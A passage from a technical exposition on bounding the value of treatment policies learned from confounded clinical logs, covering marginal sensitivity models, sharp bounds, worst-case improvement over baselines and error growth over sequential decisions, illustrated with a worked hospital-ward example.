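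The clone's death rate could be anywhere from 0.125 to 0.375. The hospital's limit of 0.20 lies inside this range, so we cannot confirm from the log that the clone is safe enough. The ordinary estimate of 0.1875 is only slightly below the limit, and the highest possible death rate reaches 0.20 when Λ is only 1.13. A cue has this strength if it raises the probability of treatment from 50% to 53% for some patients and lowers it to 47% for others. At no value of Λ could we show from the log that the clone exceeds the limit, because a larger Λ only lowers the bottom of the range.

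Knowledge of the ward can narrow the range. If an analyst can argue that the doctors use the cue well on balance, the clone's value is at most the doctors' 0.8125. The death rate then lies between 0.1875 and 0.375, a range that still includes 0.20.

The calculation can give too wide a range when there are three or more actions. Suppose each of three actions has an overall probability of 1/3 and Λ = 3. A cue can then raise an action's probability to 0.6 or lower it to 0.14. The worst case for each action requires patients at these extremes, but no three of these values add up to 1, so the worst cases for all three actions cannot generally occur together. Bruns-Smith and Zhou give a counterexample of this kind and conclude that the bounds remain valid but may be loose. Hess and colleagues use the same limits for each action and present the combined bound as the narrowest possible for any number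 of actions. The counterexample is evidence against that claim, though the bound is still safe to use.

### Why early intervals were too wide

An interval is *sharp* if every value in it is compatible with both the log and the assumption. An interval that is too wide is still valid, but Dorn and Guo warn that it may lead an analyst to dismiss a result as sensitive to hidden confounding when the real problem is that the method was too conservative.

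Zhao and colleagues' method, for example, lets each record have any weight within the limits, then rescales the weights for each action so that they average 1 over the whole log. Computing the solution only requires sorting the outcomes and finding a cut-off. The method does not make the weights average 1 within each logged state, but this makes no difference on the ward as described so far, where all patients have the same logged state.

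Now suppose the log also records whether each patient was stable on arrival. Half were stable, and the doctors treated half of each group. Among treated patients, 95% of the stable ones survived and 70% of the unstable ones did, so the overall rate is still 0.825. With Λ = 3, Zhao and colleagues' method again gives 0.65 as the lowest value of treating everyone. It assigns a weight of 2 to every treated patient who died, and most of them were unstable. The weights imply that at least 213 of the 400 patients were unstable, but the log records 200. Applying the formula to each group separately gives lowest values of 0.90 for stable patients and 0.467 for unstable ones. Their average, 0.683, is the sharp bound.

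The difference can be much larger. Dorn and Guo consider an outcome that equals a recorded measurement plus random noise of standard deviation 1, where the doctors treat half the patients at every level of the measurement. With Λ = 2, the average outcome under treatment lies within 0.27 of its estimate. The older interval is wider by a factor of at least √(σ² + 1), where σ is the standard deviation of the measurement. If σ is 3, the older interval extends at least 0.85 in each direction, even with unlimited data.

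Dorn and Guo found that one additional constraint is enough, even when states consist of continuous measurements and the correct average must hold in infinitely many of them. In the worst case, each logged state has a cut-off outcome that separates the heavily weighted records from the rest. Their method, *quantile balancing*, estimates these cut-offs by regression, then allows only weights under which the average cut-off among treated patients matches its ordinary importance-weighted average. In large samples, poor estimates of the cut-offs make the interval too wide but never too narrow.

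In simulations with a small sample of 500 records, Dorn and Guo's nominal 90% intervals contained the whole sharp range only 85.4% of the time when they estimated the cut-offs with a correctly specified linear model. Zhao and colleagues' wider intervals contained it every time. When records are few, some of the precision gained by a sharp method may therefore be illusory for a safety guarantee.

Dorn and colleagues' later estimator is based on the mean of the worst share. In large samples, its bounds are valid if either the model of the doctors' choices or the outcome regression is correct, even if the estimated cut-offs are wrong. For yes-or-no outcomes such as survival, it needs no estimate of the cut-offs.

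Ishikawa and colleagues treat the search for the worst case as a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve reliably. They replace the infinitely many constraints with a chosen number of functions of the logged state and action, built with kernels, which measure how similar two cases are. Quantile balancing is the special case that uses one particular function. The method also handles continuous actions, such as dose size. On 1,000 simulated records, its intervals were narrower than those from quantile balancing, which were narrower than those from Zhao and colleagues' method.

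Each added function tightens the constraints and can narrow the interval, but a narrower interval is not necessarily better. With as many independent functions as records, only the ordinary weights satisfy the constraints, so the method returns the usual estimate, as if there were no hidden confounding. Ishikawa and colleagues suggest choosing the number of functions with standard checks for overfitting, which gave about 20 in their example.

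Hess and colleagues apply the weight limits directly to a policy's value and derive an estimator designed to have the lowest possible variance in large samples. They also point out that the bounds Kallus and Zhou described as sharp are not sharp, because the weights behind them, like those of Zhao and colleagues, only need to average correctly over the whole log. This matters most when choosing a policy, since a loose bound can hide a real improvement.

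Recording information that better predicts the outcome can narrow even a sharp interval. Dorn and Guo work this out for outcomes normally distributed around a prediction from the logged state and action. With Λ = 3, hidden confounding could then shift the estimated average treatment effect by up to 0.85 times the standard deviation of the outcomes around that prediction. If the logged state and action predicted the outcome perfectly, hidden confounding could not shift the estimate, however large Λ was.

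### Limiting the total deviation

Even a sharp bound may depend on an implausible worst case. In the ward's worst case, treatment saves every patient of type A and kills 70% of type B, who would all have survived without it, and the doctors' cue would separate the two types perfectly. With a graded outcome, such as days of survival, the worst case also makes the weights jump by a factor of three between patients whose outcomes fall just either side of the cut-off.

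Zhao and colleagues suggest removing such jumps by requiring similar patients with similar outcomes to have similar weights. This adds a constraint for every ordered pair of records, so their fast sorting method no longer works. Kallus and Zhou address a different kind of pessimism, which comes from letting every weight reach its limit. This may be reasonable if patients choose their own treatment, since hidden reasons may affect every record, but it makes little sense if the concern is about exceptions, such as a small group with an unrecorded risk factor.

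They therefore propose a *budgeted* uncertainty set, which keeps each weight within the odds limit and also keeps the average distance between the weights and their ordinary values within a budget, Λ. On the ward, the ordinary value is 1 after the scaling used above. In the worst case for treating everyone, a quarter of the weights are 1 above it and the rest are 1/3 below, an average distance of 0.5. If we halve the budget from 0.5 to 0.25 and still require the weights to average 1, the lowest value of treating everyone rises from 0.65 to 0.70. The highest value stays at 0.883 because the weights that produce it have an average distance below 0.25.

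The ward's actual cue is milder still. Only the average weight of patients with the same outcome affects the estimate. Among treated patients, this average is 1.43 for those who died and 0.91 for those who survived, so the average distance from 1 is 0.15. The cue pushes every patient's odds to the limit but predicts death imperfectly, since 15 of the 35 treated patients who died had u = 1. With a budget of 0.15, the lowest possible value of treating everyone is exactly the true value, 0.75, and with any smaller budget the range would exclude the true value.

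The analyst cannot determine this figure from the log, so the budget is a second untestable assumption. Kallus and Zhou suggest setting it as a fraction of the largest deviation that the odds limit allows, but choosing the fraction is still a matter of judgement. In a related approach, Ishikawa and colleagues replace the hard limit on each patient's record with a limit on the average divergence between the doctors' true and estimated action probabilities. The analyst still has to choose the size of this limit.

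For the clone, a budget of 0.25 for each action lowers the highest possible death rate from 0.375 to 0.3125, still well above the hospital's limit. To lower it to 0.20, the analyst would have to justify a budget of 0.025, a sixth of the budget needed to account for the ward's cue among treated patients.

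## Choosing a policy that beats the baseline under every allowed confounding

To decide whether a new policy can safely replace the baseline, a hospital analyst can compute its *worst-case improvement*, the smallest difference in value (new policy minus baseline) compatible with both the log and the assumed Λ. A separate range for each policy's value does not settle this choice on its own. If the worst-case improvement is positive, the new policy is better than the baseline for any hidden cue no stronger than assumed. If no candidate has a positive worst-case improvement, the hospital keeps the baseline.

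### Searching for the best worst case

Kallus and Zhou compare each candidate policy π with a baseline π₀ that the analyst fixes in advance. Their outcomes are losses, so they minimise the largest possible regret, meaning the candidate's expected loss minus the baseline's. With rewards, the same method maximises the smallest possible improvement:

improvement of π over π₀ = sum over actions a of the weighted average, over records with action a, of [ (π(a | s) − π₀(a | s)) × reward ]

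The quantity in square brackets is the record's contribution. It is positive if the candidate takes the logged action more often than the baseline does and the reward was positive. The correct weights depend on the hidden cue, but the marginal sensitivity model limits them, to between 2/3 and 2 on the ward at Λ = 3. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Compute each record's contribution under the current candidate.
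2. For each action, sort the records from the lowest contribution to the highest.
3. Give the largest allowed weight to the records below a cut-off and the smallest to the rest, then rescale the weights so that they average 1. Move the cut-off up the list until the weighted average stops falling.
4. Add up the lowest averages for all the actions. The total is the candidate's worst-case improvement.
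5. Adjust the candidate slightly so that it does better under the weights just found, and return to step 1.

One cut-off per action is enough, because moving weight from a higher contribution to a lower one always reduces the average.

Suppose the candidate treats everyone on the ward and the baseline treats no one. Each treated patient contributes 1 if they survived and 0 if they died. With the cut-off just above the 35 who died, those patients get a weight of 2 and the 165 survivors get 2/3, so the weighted average falls from 0.825 to 0.611. This is the lowest it can go, because moving the cut-off further would give more weight to survivors. Each untreated survivor contributes −1, because the candidate would give up that outcome, and the worst average for the untreated patients is −0.923. The worst-case improvement is therefore 0.611 − 0.923 = −0.312, while the actual improvement is +0.05.

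This is more pessimistic than Λ = 3 requires. The treated patients' weights average 0.9 before rescaling, and dividing by 0.9 raises the weight of those who died from 2 to 2.22, which is above the limit. If the weights must both average 1 and stay within the limits, the treated patients' average outcome cannot fall below 0.65, and the worst-case improvement is −0.217. The earlier figure of 0.65 for Zhao and colleagues' method also depends on this requirement; with rescaling alone, it would be 0.611.

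The search in step 5 can stop at a policy that no small change improves, even when a very different policy would be better. In their simulations, Kallus and Zhou therefore ran the search from 15 random starting points and kept the best result. If its worst-case improvement was negative, they returned the baseline. They also give a version for decision trees that uses integer optimisation.

### What the guarantee requires

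If the baseline is among the policies that the search can choose, the best worst-case improvement is never below zero, because the baseline's improvement over itself is exactly zero. Kallus and Zhou prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true improvement ≥ estimated worst-case improvement − error term,

where the error term shrinks with the square root of the number of records. The proof needs four conditions:

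- Rewards lie within known limits.
- The candidates come from a class of limited complexity, such as logistic rules or decision trees of bounded depth. A rule that could make an exception for every patient would fit chance results.
- Whatever a patient's outcome under an action would be, the demonstrators had at least some minimum probability of taking that action.
- The hidden cue is no stronger than the assumed Λ allows.

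The analyst has to assume the last two conditions because they concern outcomes and cues that the log does not contain. The proof also assumes that the demonstrators' action probabilities are known. Estimating them adds error, which normally shrinks with more records.

The guarantee is numerically weak. Part of the error term is a constant that Kallus and Zhou do not specify. Even if we set that constant to zero, the error term for the ward's 400 records at δ = 0.05 is about 1.6, which exceeds the largest possible difference between two survival rates, 1. Reducing the error term to 0.05 would take about 390,000 records. The theorem is more useful as proof that hidden confounding does not stop the error from shrinking as records are added.

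The guarantee also doesn't compare the policy with the informed demonstrators. The baseline π₀ must be a rule based on the logged state. Kallus and Zhou describe it as the current standard of care, usually no treatment, though it could also be a clinical guideline. The ward's doctors use the bedside cue, so no such rule can represent them. A policy could pass the test against "treat no one", which has a survival rate of 0.70, and still be much worse than the doctors.

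### The same policy against different baselines

Without hidden confounding, changing the baseline adds the same amount to every candidate's estimated improvement, so it does not affect which policy the search selects. With hidden confounding, the choice of baseline can affect the selection, because the worst case for a candidate may also be a bad case for the baseline.

The table compares treating everyone on the ward with three baselines, using sharp bounds at Λ = 3.

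| Baseline | Lowest improvement | Highest improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | −0.217 | +0.283 | +0.05 |
| Pooled clone, bounded jointly | −0.108 | +0.142 | +0.025 |
| Pooled clone, bounded separately | −0.225 | +0.258 | +0.025 |
| Informed doctors | −0.163 | +0.071 | −0.0625 |

The clone already treats half the patients, so treating everyone changes treatment only for the other half. The improvement is half the drug's average effect, and its limits are half those for "treat no one". This is a *joint* bound because it compares both policies on the same possible ward.

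A separate bound subtracts the clone's highest possible value, 0.875, from the lowest possible value of treating everyone, 0.65. No ward could produce the result, −0.225, because the first figure requires a ward where 88% of patients would survive with treatment and the second requires one where 65% would. If the clone were compared with itself, separate bounds would allow it to be 0.25 worse than itself. Hess and colleagues bound improvement over a baseline in this way. Their bound is valid, but it can fail to detect a real improvement.

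When the informed doctors are the baseline, the only uncertainty about treating everyone is how the 200 patients they left untreated would have fared with treatment. Without it, 20% of them died. At Λ = 3, their death rate with treatment could have been anywhere from 5.8% to 52.5%. These patients are half the ward, so the improvement for the whole ward is half the difference from 20%, between −0.163 and +0.071. This range is narrower than with "treat no one" as the baseline because the doctors' value is known.

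The untreated patients' death rate under treatment could be as high as 0.175 × Λ. Treating everyone is certain to beat the doctors only if this rate is below 0.20, so Λ must be less than about 1.14. The joint bounds for the clone and for "treat no one" happen to give the same limit. The limit is 1.07 with separate bounds for the clone and 1.09 with Kallus and Zhou's rescaled weights. All these limits assume unlimited data.

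With enough records, an analyst who assumed Λ = 1.1 would therefore conclude that treating everyone beats the doctors' policy. On the actual ward, where Λ is 3, treating everyone would cause 25 more deaths per 400 patients.

### The logged mean as the baseline

Joshi and colleagues use the mean logged reward as their baseline, so they compare new policies with the informed demonstrators. They combine the logs with data from randomised trials instead of limiting the strength of the hidden cue. The trials recorded only some of the features the new policy will use.

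The trial data are essential, because logs alone can never show an improvement over this baseline without further assumptions. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and any outcome missing from the log might have been a failure. A new policy then gets credit only for logged successes that it would have repeated:

lowest value of π = sum over s and a of [ π(a | s) × share of all cases with state s, action a and a success ]

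No probability π(a | s) exceeds 1, so replacing each one with 1 cannot lower the sum. The sum then becomes the share of all cases that ended in success, which is the logged mean. The lowest value of π can therefore equal the logged mean but never exceed it, however many records there are. The same argument works for graded rewards if we measure them from the lowest possible reward.

On the ward, treating everyone has the highest lower limit of any policy, at 0.4125, compared with the doctors' 0.8125. To show that treating everyone is an improvement, an analyst would need outside evidence that more than 80% of the untreated patients would have survived with treatment.

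A small example from Joshi and colleagues shows what trials can add. The right action depends on two yes-or-no features, and the demonstrators in effect choose by tossing a coin, so they succeed half the time. One combination of features covers 81% of cases, and one of the two actions always succeeds there. The demonstrators take that action in only half of these cases, so the logs alone guarantee success in 40.5% of all cases.

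A trial of that action that recorded only the first feature raises the guaranteed figure to 76.5%. The trial measures how often the action succeeds among everyone with the relevant value of that feature, and the analyst subtracts the successes that might belong to people with the wrong value of the second feature. Adding a trial that recorded only the second feature raises the figure to 80.5%. For the best policy across all four combinations, the guaranteed success rate is exactly 50% with the logs alone, the same as the demonstrators' rate, and at least 90% with both trials.

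Joshi and colleagues prove that no better lower bound follows from these sources without more assumptions. But their published algorithm returns the policy with the highest lower bound without checking whether that bound exceeds the logged mean, so a user has to check this before calling the policy safe. In a complete trial on the ward, the survival rates would be 0.75 with treatment and 0.70 without, both below the doctors' rate.

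### Maximising the lowest value or the lowest improvement

Two recent methods replace the search for worst-case weights with a direct formula based on the average of the worst share of outcomes. Hess and colleagues use this formula to estimate a policy's lowest possible value for any number of actions. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, revised in July 2026, estimates both that value and the policy's lowest possible improvement over a baseline, mainly for two actions.

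Both methods add a correction to the estimate, so that small errors in the fitted action probabilities and outcome models largely cancel out. Kallus and Zhou's estimate lacks this correction and divides by estimated probabilities, so a small error in a rare action's probability can change the result a great deal. The corrected methods also work with flexible machine-learning models, whose estimates converge to the truth more slowly than those of a correctly specified logistic model. Both methods still depend on the assumed Λ.

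Hess and colleagues accept that the earlier algorithm's bounds on improvement are sharp and object only to the implied bounds on value, whereas *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* describes the bound on improvement as loose. The ward example supports the second view, since the algorithm gives −0.312 where the sharp bound is −0.217. Hess and colleagues describe the allowed weights as both averaging 1 and staying within their limits, but the earlier algorithm lets rescaled weights exceed those limits.

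They also disagree about whether it matters which quantity an analyst maximises. Hess and colleagues call the two aims equivalent. This is true of their separate bound, because it subtracts the same number, the baseline's highest value, from every candidate's lowest value. It is not true of the joint bound. At Λ = 3, the drug's average effect on the ward lies between −0.217 and +0.283, and different aims lead to different policies:

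| Aim | Share of patients treated | Actual survival |
|---|---|---|
| Largest worst-case improvement over treating no one | 0% | 0.70 |
| Largest worst-case improvement over the clone | 50% | 0.725 |
| Largest worst-case improvement over treating everyone | 100% | 0.75 |
| Highest worst-case value | 100% | 0.75 |
| Smallest worst-case shortfall from the best policy | 57% | 0.728 |

The first three rows follow a rule that *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* derives for any fixed baseline. The rule treats everyone in a logged state if the drug's lowest possible effect there is positive, treats no one if its highest possible effect is negative, and otherwise follows the baseline. The method therefore returns whichever baseline the analyst chose. Maximising the worst-case value avoids this dependence, but does not guarantee an improvement over any policy. It selects treating everyone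 because 0.65 is higher than 0.60, even though the doctors achieve 0.8125.

In the same paper's simulations, where the true Λ was about 4.5, a method that assumed no hidden confounding treated 95% of people. When the assumed Λ was too low, maximising the worst-case improvement over no treatment gave better average results than maximising the worst-case value. The improvement criterion did worse when the assumed Λ was too high, because it withheld treatment from too many people.

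The difference was also large in real data on 9,223 applicants to an American job-training programme. With no hidden confounding, both criteria led to training nearly everyone. At Λ = 1.5, almost nobody had a guaranteed gain over no training. At Λ = 2, maximising the worst-case value still meant training people with at least 10.5 years of education who had earned less than $35,144 before the programme, but at Λ = 2.5 it meant training under 5% of applicants. Nobody has tested either criterion's recommendations on new applicants.

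Hess and colleagues tested their method in simulations where the true values were known. The table gives the average gain over random treatment when both robust methods used the correct Λ.

| True Λ | Ordinary importance weighting | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

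When confounding was mild, protecting against it made results worse overall. At higher levels of confounding, the newer method did much better than the others, although its results varied widely between runs at Λ = 16. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Kallus and Zhou, whose method is designed to avoid doing worse than a baseline and gives up possible gains to do so.

### Tests against randomised trials

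A randomised trial can show whether a policy learned from confounded records helps. Kallus and Zhou used treating no one as the baseline and learned policies from 48,458 observational records of hormone therapy in the Women's Health Initiative. They then estimated the policies' value on 13,594 records from the initiative's parallel trial.

The outcome was systolic blood pressure, and Kallus and Zhou added an artificial bonus for every treated woman to represent the therapy's other benefits. They varied the bonus from the equivalent of a 0.5-unit fall in blood pressure to a 1.5-unit fall, and learned new policies each time. The results fell into three ranges:

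| Bonus for treatment | Ordinary learning | Robust learning |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.7 | Worse than treating no one | Defaulted to treating almost no one |
| About 0.7 to 1.0 | Worse than treating no one | Better than treating no one, at moderate Λ |
| Above about 1.0 | Better than treating no one | Defaulted towards no treatment and lost most of the benefit |

In the middle range, the robust policies tended to treat younger women. This fits the medical view that the therapy's risks outweigh its benefits mainly in older women. In the top range, caution was a mistake because treatment was good for almost everyone.

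The study is good evidence that real confounding can make ordinary policy learning harmful and that the robust method can prevent this harm. The evidence for improvement is weaker because it depends on an artificial reward and only some values of Λ produced a gain. An analyst without a trial would have had to choose one of those values in advance. The outcome was also blood pressure rather than heart disease, the condition that exposed the original confounding.

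Two other tests added confounding to trial data. The International Stroke Trial randomly assigned 19,435 patients to aspirin, heparin (a drug that prevents clotting), both or neither. Joshi and colleagues selected aspirin patients based on age, sex, blood pressure and whether they were fully conscious, then hid the last variable. The reward was survival at six months. On the held-out 30% of the data, their policies did better than the behaviour policy, but adding bounds from partial trial data made little difference. Aspirin's effect was small and limited to a narrow range of blood pressures.

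Joshi and colleagues label the behaviour policy in the comparison as a function of age, sex and blood pressure only, so it appears to be a clone that lacks the hidden cue. Beating it does not show that the learned policies would beat informed demonstrators. The policy learned from the logs alone also beat it, even though no bound from logs alone can exceed the logged mean. That policy may be good, but a hospital would need a guarantee before using it, and success in this test does not provide one.

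Hess and colleagues used all four treatments from the same trial, with days until death as the outcome. They deleted 60% of the untreated patients with above-average diastolic blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure, then hid the blood pressure readings. Their method gave the largest gain over random treatment, and its results were stable over a wide range of Λ. Kallus and Zhou's method quickly reverted to its baseline as Λ rose.

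The method did best at Λ = 24, which seems too large to be a correct allowance for the hidden cue. If the four treatments were equally common and half the patients had above-average pressure, the deletions would change the odds of a treatment by a factor of only about 2. The method did poorly at very small values of Λ. The test is therefore better evidence that maximising the lowest value can produce a good policy than that an accurate Λ will lead to one.

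### When the baseline cannot be put into practice

Falling back on the baseline is safe only if someone can carry out the baseline and it matches current practice. If the hospital applies the joint bound to the ward at Λ = 3 with "treat no one" as the baseline, the method will return "treat no one". Software could easily follow this rule, but the doctors currently treat half the patients. If the hospital followed it, survival would fall from 0.8125 to 0.70, which is 45 more deaths among every 400 patients.

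The doctors' own practice is a safe fallback as long as the doctors continue to make the decisions. If the hospital wants a policy because it can no longer staff the ward, it can no longer fall back on their practice. Their survival rate of 0.8125 still shows how much the hospital stands to lose, but the fallback would be the pooled clone, with a survival rate of 0.725. Laroche and colleagues' baseline bootstrapping has the same limitation when its baseline comes from pooled records.

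In that situation, the hospital has to choose among policies that use only the logged state, and it can reasonably pick the one with the highest worst-case value. At Λ = 3 that policy is to treat everyone, which happens to be the best of those policies on this ward. However, the hospital could not call the change a safe improvement on its doctors, and none of the available policies would keep deaths within its 20% limit.

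If the doctors are staying, the analyst can let the policy leave some decisions to them. An appendix to *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* gives a method for this, in which a policy can leave decisions in some logged states to the people who make them now. At Λ = 3, the method would leave all the ward's decisions to the doctors. The method sets the value of this option to the mean logged reward in those states, which is correct only if the same people keep seeing the same cues and acting on them as before.

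## Bias and bounds over a sequence of decisions

So far, the ward's doctors have made one decision per patient. In intensive care, doctors adjust drugs and fluids every few hours, and each decision affects the patient's condition at the next one. A hidden cue that only slightly distorts one decision can then badly distort the estimated value of a whole policy. The size of this distortion depends largely on whether the cue changes between decisions or stays the same.

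### A weak cue over ten decisions

Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which the actions have no effect at all. Half of all cases have u = 1 and succeed whatever anyone does, and the other half have u = 0 and fail. At each step, the demonstrators choose action 1 slightly more often when u = 1:

probability of action 1 = √Γ / (1 + √Γ) if u = 1, and 1 / (1 + √Γ) if u = 0

With Γ = 2, these probabilities are 0.586 and 0.414, so the cue is much weaker than the ward's, where Γ = 9. Each time a case gets action 1, the odds that it has u = 1 rise by a factor of √2. After ten such actions, the odds are 32 to 1.

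| Decisions, all of them action 1 | Success rate in the logs | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.586 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 32/33, or 0.970 | 0.5 |

Only 1 in 33 cases that always got action 0 succeeds, so action 1 appears almost to guarantee success. With a cue as strong as the ward's, three decisions would produce a similar bias. If a patient's cue stayed the same throughout, 27 of every 28 patients whom the doctors treated three times in a row would have u = 1, compared with half of all patients.

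Importance weighting does not correct this. If the analyst estimates each action's probability from the whole history of the case, the estimated value of always taking action 1 is 32/33. If the analyst uses the pooled clone's probability of 0.5 at every step, each case with ten 1s gets a weight of 1,024, and the estimated success rate is an impossible 2.44. The weights then average 2.51 instead of 1. Checking this average cannot detect a hidden confounder in a single decision, but over several decisions it can show that earlier actions predict later ones. Estimating the probabilities from the whole history restores the average to 1 but does not remove the bias.

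### Cues that change and cues that persist

The bias grows in this example because the cue never changes. Suppose instead that u were redrawn at random at each of the ten steps, and each step with u = 1 earned a tenth of the total reward. Cases that always got action 1 would then average 0.586, the same as for a single decision.

*Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik, Lu and colleagues, 2022) calls a cue *memoryless* if it is drawn anew at each step, with a distribution that may depend on the current logged state but not on earlier cues, states or actions. Its examples are an accident in the middle of treatment and a supply shock that moves the price of oil. The opposite extreme is a cue that stays fixed for the whole trajectory, such as a genetic condition. Many real cues fall between the two, such as a patient's pallor, which can change from day to day but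 usually resembles the previous day's.

If each patient keeps the same doctor, the doctor's identity is also a fixed cue. Suppose one doctor treats every day and another never treats, and each looks after half the patients for ten days. The pooled clone treats with probability 0.5 each day, so it would give almost every patient a mix of treated and untreated days, which no patient in the log received. Importance weights based on the clone's probabilities would average 512 for the policy of always treating. This happens even if neither doctor uses any information beyond the logged state. Probabilities estimated from each patient's history avoid the problem, because a patient treated on the first day is then certain to be treated on the others.

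Analysts can partly test whether cues are fresh. Bruns-Smith and Zhou point out that if they are, the next logged state depends only on the current logged state and action. So if earlier records help predict the next state even when the current state and action are known, some unrecorded factor persists over time. Passing the test does not rule out confounding, because a fresh cue can still influence both the action and what follows.

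### How large the error can grow

Even with fresh cues, two different worlds can produce the same log and give a policy very different values. Kausik and colleagues construct such a pair, in which action 1 leads to a reward of 1 when the cue is favourable and 0 when it is not. A number ε controls how far the worlds differ. With ε = 0.1, they look like this:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with a favourable cue | 60% | 40% |
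| Demonstrators take action 1 when the cue is favourable | 40% | 60% |
| Demonstrators take action 1 when it is unfavourable | 60% | 40% |
| Frequency of action 1 in the log | 48% | 48% |
| Success rate of action 1 in the log | 50% | 50% |
| Total reward from always taking action 1, over ten steps | 6 | 4 |

The results of the other action also match. In general, the two values differ by 2εH over H steps. Any method must give the same answer for both worlds, so its error is εH or more in at least one of them, however long the log. In this example, a cue with Λ of about 1.6 is enough.

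Standard methods such as fitted Q-evaluation, which Rhee used for the stroke registry, may do worse. Fitted Q-evaluation starts at the last decision and works backwards, using the predicted value of each state as part of the return for the decision before it. If Λ = 1 + ε, the estimated value of everything that follows can be off by a factor of about 1 + ε at each step. The first decision has H − 1 rewards after it, the next has H − 2, and so on, so the errors can add up to roughly εH²/2, and doubling the number of decisions could quadruple the total. Kausik and colleagues prove that, for fresh cues and small ε, the error is at most of order εH².

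Whether the error grows like H or like H² depends on how long a disturbance lasts. Bruns-Smith and Zhou study a simple model in which the next state is θ times the current state plus random noise, and the reward is proportional to the next state. They derive a limit on how far the worst-case value can fall below the ordinary estimate:

- If θ is between −1 and 1, disturbances fade and the limit grows in proportion to H.
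- If θ is exactly 1, disturbances persist and it grows in proportion to H².
- If θ is greater than 1, disturbances grow and so does the limit, exponentially.

In all three cases, the limit grows only with the logarithm of Λ, so in this model at least, a long sequence is a bigger problem than a strong cue.

These results do not hold for persistent cues. Kausik and colleagues prove that fitted Q-evaluation can fail completely in this case, even with unlimited data and demonstrators who ignore the cue. In their example, the policy's true value grows in proportion to H, but the estimate grows only with the logarithm of H.

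A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose half of all patients survive a day only if treated, the other half survive a day only if untreated, and a doctor decides by coin toss each morning. If the doctor instead treated everyone every day, half the patients would survive all ten days and the rest would die on the first, so the average survival would be five days. In the log, half of the patients treated on any given day survive it, because the patients still alive each morning are split equally between the two kinds. Fitted Q-evaluation therefore predicts that treating everyone would give an average survival of 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …, or about one day.

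The doctor's coin flip does not depend on the patient's constitution, so Λ = 1, and a bound based on fitted Q-evaluation would give the same wrong answer with no margin for error. The problem can be detected in the log, because patients who survived treatment yesterday always survive it today. Importance weighting over whole trajectories gives the correct answer of five days, but it uses only the few patients whom the doctor happened to treat every day.

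### Sorting trajectories by a fixed cue

A cue that never changes affects every step, so a long trajectory can reveal it. Kausik and colleagues use this in a method with four steps:

1. Sort the trajectories into groups according to how states follow one another.
2. Use each group's share of the log as an estimate of how common its cue is.
3. Evaluate the new policy separately within each group.
4. Average the results, weighted by the groups' shares.

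Everyone in a group has the same cue, so the cue no longer confounds anything. The method gives a single value instead of a range and needs no Λ. As the number of trajectories grows, the estimate approaches the true value.

The proof requires the analyst to know how many cues there are. For every pair of cues, there must also be an action that the demonstrators often take in some state and that leads to clearly different next states under the two cues. Each trajectory must be long enough to settle into its typical pattern, and Kausik and colleagues show that this requirement is unavoidable. The method would not separate two doctors who differ only in how often they treat, because their patients respond to treatment in the same way.

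They tested it on a sepsis simulator, a program that generates artificial patients, after hiding whether each patient had diabetes. The evaluated policy was an equal mixture of the simulated doctors' behaviour towards patients with and without diabetes, so it resembled a pooled clone. Evaluation and policy learning both clearly outperformed versions that ignored the hidden diagnosis. However, the simulated trajectories had 60 steps, while Bruns-Smith and Zhou's analysis of real sepsis records, described below, covers only 11, which may be too few to sort patients reliably.

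### When only one decision is confounded

In some settings, an expert makes the first decision using unrecorded impressions, and staff then follow a protocol based on recorded measurements. Namkoong and colleagues develop bounds for this case, where only the first decision is confounded. They use Rosenbaum's Γ to limit how much the expert's impressions can influence that decision.

Dividing every positive return by Γ and multiplying every negative one by Γ gives a crude lower bound. On the ward, with Γ = 9, the value of treating everyone is at least 0.825 / 9 ≈ 0.09.

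The better method bounds only the outcomes of patients who did not receive the action that the new policy would choose. For them, it finds the value κ at which the shortfalls of worse outcomes, multiplied by Γ, balance the surpluses of better ones. Among the ward's treated patients, 17.5% died and 82.5% survived, so

9 × 0.175 × κ = 0.825 × (1 − κ), which gives κ = 0.344.

Half the patients received treatment, so the lower bound is (0.825 + 0.344) / 2 = 0.584. This is the figure given earlier for Rosenbaum's model, and it is far more useful than 0.09.

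When other decisions follow, the method first multiplies each return by the importance weights for those decisions. It then finds κ for each recorded history by regression, with a penalty that counts errors on worse outcomes Γ times as heavily. This takes one regression per action, whereas bounding every possible sequence of actions separately would take 32,768 regressions in a problem with eight actions and five steps.

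Namkoong and colleagues also used the sepsis simulator, with at most five decisions and a reward of 1 for discharge or −1 for death. They made the simulated doctors more likely to give antibiotics at the first step to patients who would do better anyway. Giving antibiotics immediately was the better policy, but ordinary evaluation overestimated its advantage.

With the true Γ set to 5, the new method showed that immediate antibiotics were better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. The crude bound showed this only up to 1.75, so an analyst using it would have dismissed a correct conclusion.

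A second simulation modeled speech therapy for children with autism, in which clinicians decided after 12 weeks whether to add a speech-generating device. In one version, an adaptive policy that started with therapy alone and added the device for slow responders was worse than using the device throughout, but ordinary evaluation ranked it higher. At Γ = 2, the bounds showed that hidden confounding could explain the apparent advantage. In another version, the adaptive policy was better, and the bounds supported that conclusion up to Γ = 4.2.

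These results assume that confounding occurs at only one known step. If the signs of undiagnosed heart failure affected a doctor's later decisions about fluids as well as the first decision about antibiotics, the bounds could be too narrow. Allowing for even two confounded decisions creates an optimisation problem that the method's current techniques cannot solve. As is usual with importance weighting, estimation also gets harder as the sequence gets longer, and Namkoong and colleagues found it difficult beyond about ten steps.

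### A worst case at every step

Bruns-Smith and Zhou allow a hidden cue to affect every decision, provided that it is fresh each time. Such a cue makes the log misstate how likely each next state is. For action a in state s, the logs show

observed probability of next state s′ = average over u of [ true probability of s′ given s, a and u × b(a | s, u) / b(a | s) ].

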